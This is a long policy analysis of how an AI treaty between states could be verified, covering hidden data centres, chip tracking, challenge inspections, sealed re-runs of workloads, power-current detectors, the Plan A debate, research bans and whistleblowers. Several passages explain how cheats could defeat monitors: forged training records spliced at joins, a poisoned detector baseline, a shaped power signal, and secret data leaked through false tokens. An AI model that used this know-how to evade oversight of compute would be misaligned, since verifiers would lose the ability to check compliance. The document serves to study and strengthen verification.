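The method works well on big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues agree that intelligence agencies can probably find sites of that size, but are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A state could bury the power lines to a large site, but satellite images would show the digging.

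Inspectors can also use electricity records to estimate how much computing a site does. Wasil and colleagues compare this with how economists have used energy consumption to question China's growth figures. They warn that the estimate may be so coarse that it reveals only large violations.

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. At that rate, the 29,000 H100s in the imaginary treaty's forbidden run would draw about 35 megawatts in one building, well above the limit. Split evenly across six buildings, they would draw about 6 megawatts in each, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

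More efficient chips will make even a single building harder to find. Computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a building that uses 10 megawatts to run 10,000 H100s could run the equivalent of 41,000 on the same power with chips three years newer. That is more than the forbidden run needs, and satellites might miss a site that uses so little power.

A state could also hide a site where satellites would have trouble detecting it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one case in detail, a seabed site equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Once the site was running, its heat would probably be undetectable from above except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would detect it slightly better, but analysts would struggle to identify the sound.

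Maintenance would be a serious problem for the state that built it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. No technician could replace parts on site, so the builder would need a lot of spare equipment.

Construction would also be hard to hide. Fewer than 20 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise a site as ordinary industry. Their study still suggests that outside observers have the best chance of detecting a site during construction. They would miss that chance if the site was finished before anyone was looking.

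### Why MIRI's researchers prefer to track chips

Scher and Thiergart, who also wrote for MIRI, give three arguments for concentrating on chips. The first is that a state can probably hide the small groups of chips needed for a training run spread across many sites. About 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so there is plenty of ordinary computing to hide them among.

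Chips are also closer than data centres to what the treaty restricts. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI. Inspectors who had to check every medium-sized data centre would waste most of their visits, and some visits would be to classified government networks.

The last argument is that chips come from fewer than 20 factories, while a data centre can be almost anywhere. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for construction, and they think searching for buildings could work if the only sites that mattered had more than 50,000 chips.

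Baker and colleagues at RAND reach a similar conclusion. They treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements, because a state could evade both even if they worked as intended. They give a larger role to the chain of custody, intelligence work and reports from insiders. They also see a benefit in forcing a cheat to hide, because an unusual building needs specialist contractors, any of whom might talk. MIRI and RAND draw on each other's work, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

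They differ more about inspections. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for finding groups as small as 100 chips, because anyone who walks into a data centre can see what it is. Baker and colleagues emphasise that verifiers must first work out which building to enter. Verifiers can often find large sites in satellite images, but for small ones they would depend on the chip records or an informant, which supports the preference for tracking chips.

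That preference does not make up for a treaty's poor records. Only a search will find chips that disappeared before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to be the first part of a regime to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention went to controlling chips at monitored sites.

### Visiting a suspected site

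A challenge inspection checks a suspicion about one building. Under the MIRI draft, a party presents its evidence to the treaty's Executive Council. If the council approves, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accusing and accused states must have approved the inspectors, who may report only information relevant to the treaty. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

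Inspectors could do this today without new equipment. They would look for racks, cooling and heavy power connections, which are hard to remove in a day. The visit would still expose whatever else was in the building.

The voting rule is a serious flaw. The council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it.

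The limit of 20 visits also matters. Suppose inspectors use satellites and records to narrow the search to 200 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which holds a covert programme. Twenty random visits would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, just below the 11 per cent that deterred cheating in the first calculation. Spreading the chips over six of the buildings would make each site harder to see from above, but would raise the chance that inspectors find at least one to 47 per cent.

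The cheat gains overall only if smaller sites also blend in with many more innocent ones. With 2,000 suspicious buildings instead of 200, the chance of finding any of the six falls to 6 per cent. Negotiators could restore the earlier odds by allowing 200 visits a year, or verifiers could use sales records and other leads to cut the list back to 200.

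## Checking what declared data centres are used for

Inspectors know where a declared data centre is, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the options, says that governments could start on-site inspections now, but that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

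Suppose China declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and reports that it uses all of them to answer customers' questions. The forbidden run in the imaginary treaty needs 29,000 chips for 100 days. If the operator diverted that many chips to the run, customers might get slower replies at busy times, but inspectors would see the same racks as before.

An operator could leave a prohibited run out of its reports, report it as something else, or report it truthfully and hope nobody notices the violation. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems for the verifier, alongside finding undeclared sites. A sensible cheat would exploit whichever problem the verifier handles worst, so a regime is roughly as good as its weakest part.

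### Sealing a record and re-running part of it

Several research groups propose much the same check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that MIRI has also published, describes one of the most detailed versions. It assumes the two sides are hostile states with the best hackers in the world.

The operator first commits to a record of the models, code and data it used. The record contains company secrets, so the inspectors receive only hashes of it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. Once the operator has handed over the hashes, it cannot change the record undetected.

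The operator could still leave things out of its declaration, so the inspectors also want evidence that does not depend on its honesty. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, can provide this. Taps on every cable into and out of a group of chips would hash all the traffic and send the inspectors the hashes, while the operator kept the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for such a device. If the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for all the hashed traffic, the chips could have done little undeclared work.

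For a chatbot service, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips. Training is harder to tap because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much heavier traffic inside it.

The inspectors then choose some hashes at random. Suppose the operator has labelled one of them as part of a reply to a customer. The operator has to put the original traffic into a sealed computer room at the data centre. A computer there checks that the traffic matches the hash, gives the customer's question to the declared model, and compares the new answer with the old one. If the answers match, only a confirmation leaves the room.

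An operator that cannot produce the traffic, or produces traffic that does not match the hash, fails the check outright. If the traffic is genuine but the re-run gives a different result, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the inspectors have to investigate.

To check declared training, inspectors would pick two neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through, and rerun the training between them. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for physics simulations. Inspectors could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool methods invented after the records were made.

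### How many segments to check

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling chips. Divide the record into segments that each took the same amount of chip time. If a share *f* of them are forbidden and inspectors re-run *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one forbidden segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of items are forbidden and 300 are checked at random, the chance of checking at least one forbidden item is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Checking twelve would give the 11 per cent chance that was enough to deter cheating in the first calculation.

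The next table shows how many checks it would take to find the imaginary treaty's forbidden run if a state mixed it into the work of all its declared chips.

| Declared H100s | Share of the work that is forbidden | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29% | 9 |
| 1 million | 2.9% | 102 |
| 10 million | 0.29% | 1,032 |
| 100 million | 0.029% | about 10,300 |

Even the last figure is small for an automated system. Under the working draft, computers would screen millions of pieces of work a day.

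The formula assumes that the record is complete. If the operator ran the forbidden work on chips it reported as idle and recorded none of it, *f* is zero and no number of checks will find anything. The formula also assumes that the inspectors choose segments at random and that the operator learns which ones only after handing over the hashes. An operator that knew the choice in advance could make sure those segments were clean.

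Finally, the 95 per cent figure assumes that re-running a forbidden segment always reveals that it is forbidden. If only one re-run in ten does, the 300 checks succeed 26 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues discuss forged records that join pieces of different training runs, so that nearly every segment reproduces correctly and only the joins are wrong. With 10 joins among 100,000 segments, 300 checks would find one about 3 per cent of the time.

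As a remedy, they favour running tests that need little computation on every segment. One such test checks whether a model partway through training has memorised some of the data it saw most recently, as expected. Inspectors could also require the operator to use the training data in a verifiably random order, which prevents forgeries that depend on a carefully chosen sequence. Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and a random order is impossible when a model generates its own data during training.

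### Adding up the chip time

Inspectors can catch an operator that leaves work out of the record by comparing the total chip time with the reported work. In 100 days, the 100,000 chips can supply 240 million chip-hours. If the reported work accounts for only 170 million, the remaining 70 million is enough for the forbidden run.

Electricity meters can show how long the chips were active. Estimating how long the reported work should have taken is much harder, because a chip may achieve from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical speed, depending on the task and how well engineers wrote the software. The operator could do its lawful work in 170 million chip-hours and claim that it took 240 million.

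Baker and colleagues describe one option in which inspectors assume that the operator works about as efficiently as anyone can, and make it explain any extra chip time. This would cast suspicion on an honest company with mediocre engineers. The inspectors might then have to teach the company to use its chips better, even though they represent a rival state.

As with the chip count, a small percentage error amounts to many chips. If inspectors could estimate the necessary chip time to within 10 per cent, a country with 970,000 declared H100s could hide the work of 97,000 of them, enough for three forbidden runs at once. Ruling out even one run would require an error below 3 per cent. Baker and colleagues accept that measuring chips from outside is imprecise. They expect it to work best early in a regime, when a small amount of unexplained computing would do less harm.

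### Recognising training by its electric current

The current a chip draws also varies with the kind of work it does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson trained a detector only on the declared work (reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle). The detector flagged anything that looked different from that work.

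The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It also detected training disguised in four other ways. Earlier detectors had learned from labelled examples of training, and some did badly against disguises missing from those examples. One, by Rahman and Tajdari, caught only 43 per cent of the training hidden by one method.

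If each chip raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could also look for alarms that occur together, since a forbidden run would involve thousands of chips at once, while false alarms might be scattered.

The reference recording is a more serious weakness. Inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chips, and the operator might secretly train a model while they do. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all the training in one run where training and inference shared the chip. There were no extra false alarms to warn the inspectors. Testing the detector on undisguised training would not have revealed the fault either, because it still caught more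 than 99 per cent of that.

Kimpson used a small model on one chip and did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat the detector. One commentator had an AI system write a program that did real training on a model while its power use, plotted over time, traced the silhouette of a reclining man. This is probably easier than imitating a chatbot well enough to fool a sensor that takes about 200,000 readings a second, but it shows that operators have considerable control over the signal.

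### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Two runs of the same model on the same question can produce slightly different numbers. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the type of chip and the order in which it adds numbers. An honest operator could therefore fail a check that compares a re-run with the original.

Inspectors could require software that fixes the order of the calculations, or measure the normal variation in results and accept anything within it. Fixing the order seems to add little overhead. In a discussion of Plan A's monitoring, one commenter put the overhead at 5 per cent for the AI company Thinking Machines and said the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its own as minimal.

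Accepting some variation is riskier because a cheat can hide within the tolerance. Some innocent mismatches may still fall outside it, and inspectors would then struggle to tell them from cheating, as with missing chips, where honest errors were mixed up with diversions. The working draft warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but that cheats could blame malfunctions if inspectors excused every fault. It recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common and what causes them.

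### Whose computers both sides could trust

The computer in the sealed room processes the operator's secrets and checks whether the operator has complied. China would not want those secrets on an American computer, and the United States would not trust the results from a Chinese one.

For less sensitive work, recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test models without exposing them. Rival states would have less reason to rely on it. Baker and colleagues list cases in which individual researchers with small budgets defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. A factory could also sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

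According to the working draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The draft therefore proposes that each side put its own computer in the sealed room instead of sharing a chip. Both computers would re-run the same work, and no result would leave the room unless their answers matched. The parts that both sides had to trust would be simple enough to inspect, such as pieces of glass that split a beam of light between two cables. Through one of these, China could watch a copy of everything the American computer sent out. That computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would block the result, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

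Harack and colleagues suggest a related arrangement that combines simple monitoring devices at each data centre with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that could run the checks without revealing secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, includes jointly built and guarded "neutral data centers" among its options. The brief also reports that the most optimistic experts expect verification hardware that would work between states to be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think this is impossible.

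Model weights are much easier to protect than algorithms. Suppose the sealed room could leak no more than 1,000 bits per second, roughly what engineers think physical isolation can achieve. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to leak, while ten pages of text describing a new algorithm, about 30,000 characters, would take four minutes.

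Military users have even more to lose, because a single question chosen for re-running might reveal a planned operation. Exempting their chips would protect these questions but would also give the government an obvious place to put the forbidden run.

### RAND's six layers and the Safe AI Forum's three approaches

Since every method has serious weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

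| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Certify what each chip ran | States may break the features or tamper with them |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the reported work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors and re-running | Check samples of work and account for chip time | Measurements are imprecise |
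| Whistleblower programmes | Help staff to report violations | The people involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Find evidence without the other state's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Only the first three layers examine computing directly, and Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around them until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The other three layers need less preparation and could also expose tampering with the chips or sensors.

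Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, divide verification into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. In the ordinary sense of these words, audits and visits are oversight, a successful re-run is a kind of proof, and taps and meters are infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity, and discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

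Such research matters because each side will distrust any monitoring device the other designed. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on one simple, open design, perhaps develop it together, and let the inspected state take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions.

There is some interest on the Chinese side in proofs that reveal no secrets. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The cost of such proofs became an issue in the debate over Plan A.

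### The debate over Plan A's monitoring

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the technology for monitoring Plan A's jointly audited data centres would take one to two years to get ready, and that he recently recommended grants to organisations working on it. The plan depends on this technology both to catch forbidden training and to detect covert use of lawful AI systems. Under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team argued that a covert project would find it very hard to use the best lawful systems as researchers, because monitors would notice.

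The commentator who made the silhouette wrote the most detailed response and described it as a non-expert's notes. The commentator asks whether the plan's methods could slow training at declared sites by a factor of 1,000 while leaving inference mostly unaffected. Slowing training further would achieve little, because even on an optimistic estimate, undeclared sites would hold about a thousandth of the world's compute.

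One of the plan's methods is to remove the fast network that racks of chips use to exchange updates during training, leaving only the network that carries questions and answers. The commentator thinks the remaining network's speed would also have to be limited for this to be enough. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that such limits concern only the amount and rate of communication, whereas taps usually collect its content, so limits expose fewer secrets.

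The commentator considers a limit of 10 megabytes per second for each rack, which might be enough for a chatbot. At that speed, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours. But some newer training methods compress the updates and send them rarely. The commentator estimates that these methods might make training only ten times slower, although nobody has tried them on the largest models. The 100,000 chips in the example could normally complete the forbidden run in 29 days, so a tenfold slowdown would stretch it to 290 days, which a patient government might accept.

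Plan A would also wipe the racks' memory at intervals, so that any forbidden training would lose its progress. In an early test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A Plan A author replied that operators could keep the storage drives outside the racks, which might cut the time to about 43 minutes.

The commentator also objected that re-running a program can confirm that it ran as declared, but not whether it was used for training or inference. The author answered that inspectors would have a list of approved models and inference code, and anything else would fail the check. This deals with the objection, but somebody would have to approve each new model and each change to the code before a company could use it.

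Daniel Reuter and colleagues have proposed a method that would not require inspectors to read the code. Inspectors could limit the input size and computing for each re-run so that questions to a model would fit but training would not. A question a million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) takes up only about two megabytes. To reproduce one step of training for a very large model, the computer would need a copy of the model's current state, perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes.

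Plan A concedes that a re-run on a computer the inspectors trust might leak algorithms and users' data. It considers this less serious in its default version, where companies publish most of their research. Publishing makes leaked algorithms less of a concern, but customers would still expect their conversations to be private.

Cryptographic proofs could avoid the leaks. In the commentator's experiments on tiny models, proving that a declared model had produced a token took over a million times as long as producing it. Random sampling would reduce this burden, since a data centre could prove one token in every billion by setting aside 0.1 per cent of its compute. An operator could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before one was caught. The commentator first calculated that these could carry a few gigabytes of secret communication, then corrected this to tens of terabytes,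 enough for several copies of the two-terabyte model from the first section. The Plan A author accepted the point about sampling but reported that, according to experts, a proof would have to cover all the earlier tokens in a conversation and could require 10,000 times more computation. The commentator doubted that a proof had to cover the earlier tokens, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

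The same author also pointed out that a small undeclared site could do the training while declared chips produced the data for it. Inspectors at the declared site would see only approved models answering questions.

Two other critics doubt the plan for broader reasons. Davidson, writing for Forethought, worries that a government breaking the deal could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, and proposes that AI systems everywhere have safeguards against helping with this. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling the monitoring "trustless", because the parties would still have to trust the initial count of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. The sealed-room design supports Friedman's point, since it needs no chip that both sides trust but still relies on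 guards and inspectors to make sure that nobody bypasses a tap.

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) that it is setting up taps and re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing now operates an adversarial testbed like the one it proposed, and a government-funded red team controls the test plan.

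A full regime might need a tap or sensor for every chip, which Baker and colleagues say would mean making and installing millions of devices. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists manufacturing among the open questions, along with whether the light in the fastest cables would still be strong enough after a tap splits it.

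## Monitoring researchers, algorithms and companies

Taps, sensors and chip registers work best against a programme that needs many chips, but some of the research behind better AI needs very few. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the main training run, that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how much compute each one took to develop, and found that a limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed half of the improvements.

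Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Practitioners told interviewers, however, that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. A covert team could use a few chips to collect promising ideas, but to learn which of them work at scale it would need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find.

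Companies can also hide research from their own governments, as American companies often did in the Intelligence Rising games. A chip count would not expose such research. If a company has 100,000 declared chips and uses eight for a forbidden experiment, the experiment takes up 0.008 per cent of its compute, far below any error rate inspectors could hope to achieve.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

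The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI therefore restricts research as well as chips. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, because the public already has copies of many of these models that nobody can recall. For any run above 10²² operations that the bans still allow, the developer would have to submit its code and data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

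Sixteen H100s are the most that anyone could keep unmonitored. MIRI's estimate of how long they would take to reach the main ban assumes low-precision arithmetic at half their top speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years.

The last column below uses the slower speed from the earlier calculations, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

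| Threshold in the draft | Operations | 16 H100s, MIRI's speed | 16 H100s, slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors must approve the run | 10²² | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 73 days | 6 months |
| Ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 5 years |

Someone with $500,000 worth of chips would need two years to reach the main ban's threshold, which MIRI considers long enough to make the ban somewhat impractical to break. The limit on existing models is much weaker, because the same chips could exceed it in ten weeks. Ten such groups of chips working together could reach the main ban's threshold in 73 days if the links between them did not slow them down. The draft counts chips that work together as one group wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were connected.

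The research rules cover four subjects:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. These rules are meant to stop a company in one country from hiring someone in another to operate chips in a third. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted.

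The technical body would also keep a list of approved training techniques, and no run above 10²² operations could use anything else. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code, they would have evidence that somebody had been doing banned research. But a team with 16 chips could keep its runs below that threshold and never show its code to anyone.

### How much a ban could slow progress

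*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, reports estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴ after 4.2 years at the slowest rate, or after 13 months at the fastest. The unmonitored group of 16 chips could then train it in two years.

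Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the same hundredfold saving would take 42 years at the slowest rate and 11 years at the fastest. So a ban could be valuable even if a tenth of the research continued in secret.

This is probably optimistic, because a small covert team would concentrate on the best ideas and lose less than nine-tenths of its progress. It might also use AI systems to replace the missing researchers.

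### Researchers' jobs and interviews

Verifiers would start with the organisations most able to do forbidden research. Scher proposes that these organisations declare themselves and accept monitoring. Five or more employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that no restricted research was under way or planned. If they knew of such research, several people would have to lie, and each would have a personal reason to refuse. But employees can sign honestly if their managers have kept the project from them.

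The draft would also have verifiers track where researchers work. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that attendance at the top AI conferences is about 70,000. Interviewing each person once a year would take 20 interviews every working day for the first group and 280 for the second.

A leading researcher who stops publishing and has no visible employer might have joined a covert programme. But a ban would also end many honest researchers' jobs, leaving them in the same position. The draft cites a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar centre for AI researchers would give them less reason to join a covert programme and make the remaining disappearances stronger evidence of covert work.

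Verifiers would use interviews to look for contradictions between colleagues' accounts, or between what someone says and what their employer has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's government could send an observer to prevent misconduct. The observer would hear every answer, so a researcher who wanted to expose a secret programme would be unwise to do so in an interview.

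Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and Scher proposes funding research on them. Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend this because governments could easily abuse the technology. Present-day polygraphs are a poor substitute because scientists have not established that they work for screening, although the CIA requires them for all its staff.

### Informants in a state that punishes them

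Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The formula for sampling chips also applies here. If *n* people each independently have a chance *s* of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The values of *s* in the table are invented. The sizes of the larger teams are the numbers of contributors that companies have credited on well-known models.

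| People who know | Chance of a report in a year if *s* is 1 in 1,000 | If *s* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, a small team | 2% | 0.2% |
| 287, as for OpenAI's GPT-4 | 25% | 3% |
| 1,254, as for Google's Gemini | 71% | 12% |

If the threat of punishment makes people ten times less likely to talk, the risk of exposure for a programme the size of GPT-4's falls from serious to small, well below the 11 per cent that deterred cheating in the first calculation. A government would also choose its staff for loyalty, which lowers *s* further. But the published lists omit many people who would know about a secret data centre, such as builders, chip suppliers and accountants.

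The MIRI draft would forbid governments from dismissing, prosecuting or harming informants or their families. It would cancel any contract that required informants to keep quiet, and other countries would offer them asylum, though this would help only those who could leave. These protections are weakest in countries with covert programmes, where informants most need them, because a government that is already breaking the treaty would not hesitate long to break its clause on informants.

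Baker and colleagues make a more practical proposal, in which a state would have to send relevant employees on regular visits to a nearby building guarded by the verifiers. Online reporting may not be safe, because the state can film its engineers and tamper with their computers. Inside the building, employees could read their employer's declarations on a supervised computer and say whether they were true. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had talked.

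The state could leave the staff of the covert programme off the visiting list. Verifiers could compare the list with publications and social media, and a visitor might mention a missing colleague. But these methods would do little to expose a programme whose staff had never worked in public.

Money is another incentive to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in their cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher sees this as a model for AI, while the earlier MIRI draft leaves payments out because a government might see them as bribing its citizens to betray it. Payments could also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

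Identical whistleblowing rules would probably not produce equal results in the United States and China. An American engineer who distrusts the official channel can approach a newspaper or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer has fewer safe alternatives. American negotiators might therefore expect whistleblowing to reveal more about their own programmes than about China's.

### When AI systems do the research

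Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. A covert programme would then have fewer people who could reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that it would still need people to give the orders and maintain the data centre. They also suggest training AI systems to report violations. A cheat could remove this training, but whoever removed it would then know about the violation.

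Verifiers could monitor AI systems that do research more closely than human researchers, with fewer legal and moral objections. But AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware that no register covers.

This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which concentrates on training and lets people keep using existing models. MIRI judged in August 2025 that using them would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. It accepts that once AI can automate much of its own development, a treaty would also have to control how people use it, which would require more invasive checks.

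### Auditors inside companies, and spies outside

The draft would place American and Chinese auditors permanently in selected organisations whose work is hard to tell from banned research. The United States already keeps resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants. An auditor who sees the daily work can notice an undeclared team or experiment. The auditor would also see trade secrets, and may still miss a project that a few employees run elsewhere.

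Scher suggests using AI to read a company's code and research documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors never see the company's secrets. Inspectors would have to check that the company had submitted all its code and had not fooled the reviewing system. Financial auditors could look for unexplained spending on chips or salaries. A company can forge its accounts, but then more people know about the covert research.

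Current audits fall well short of this. A staff member at METR, which evaluates the risks of AI models, describes in the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR prepared a report on four leading AI companies. METR sent questionnaires, and the companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. Each question needed an obvious connection to the risk under study, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also redact what they had shared, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss it. These companies had volunteered, and a company hiding a forbidden project would cooperate less.

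Spies can intercept messages, follow payments for rented chips and recruit people close to a project without the other side's consent. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres leave a notable physical trace and research needs relatively few of them. Undercover agents could also offer jobs in a fake covert programme to see who accepts. This would identify willing individuals, but a rival would learn little about a programme that the government itself was running.

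The draft would not require any country to spy, on the assumption that all of them will. It would create an office to receive their findings, although other countries would struggle to check these. Scher proposes adding international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. Researchers need to record their experiments, so a search might find notes even if the chips were gone.

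### Scientific freedom, vague rules and surveillance

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips cannot last without such restrictions. Progress is uneven. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. Another such jump could make the thresholds ineffective with little warning, and so could a different approach to AI that needs few chips.

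This is a good argument that a treaty covering only chips would weaken, but it does not show that governments could enforce a research ban. The precedents are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous genetic experiments. This suggests that scientists may accept limits when they share the fear behind them, but many AI researchers do not share MIRI's fears.

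The definitions are a harder problem for verification. The draft restricts methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way to train a diagnostic model with a tenth of the data. The method might also improve a general-purpose model. If they publish it, a rival could call this a violation, and the researchers could honestly disagree.

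MIRI proposes letting the technical body rule on doubtful cases and revise the categories, as an American agency does for nuclear secrets. In an emergency, its director could immediately change which research is prohibited, for 30 days. This arrangement would give researchers someone to ask, but it could also make their work illegal overnight. Scher's later catalogue of 28 verification measures deliberately leaves open what research to prohibit, so nobody has yet tested the measures against an actual rule.

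Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse powers to track researchers and monitor computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They propose limiting abuse through narrow powers, public reporting and oversight by several countries.

The comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is near and would concentrate power in this way. Others will reasonably ask whether a less intrusive treaty would be enough. The safeguards also depend on which government holds the powers. A state that already watches its scientists would have a new justification for doing so, and its scientists might become even less willing to talk to foreign inspectors.

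### Publish the research or stop it?

Plan A would do nearly the opposite by having companies publish almost all their research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* would also let anyone buy computing time in the research data centres and work with the same access as the companies' staff.

The AI Futures Project argues that public records and published methods would make cheating at declared sites much harder. A company might learn to outwit a small group of overworked auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in public records. And if everyone knew the best published methods, a model that performed better than those methods could produce would stand out.

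None of this would reveal work at an undeclared site, which would publish nothing but would benefit from what others publish. Results from large experiments would be especially useful, because a small team with only a few chips could not find out for itself which ideas work at scale.

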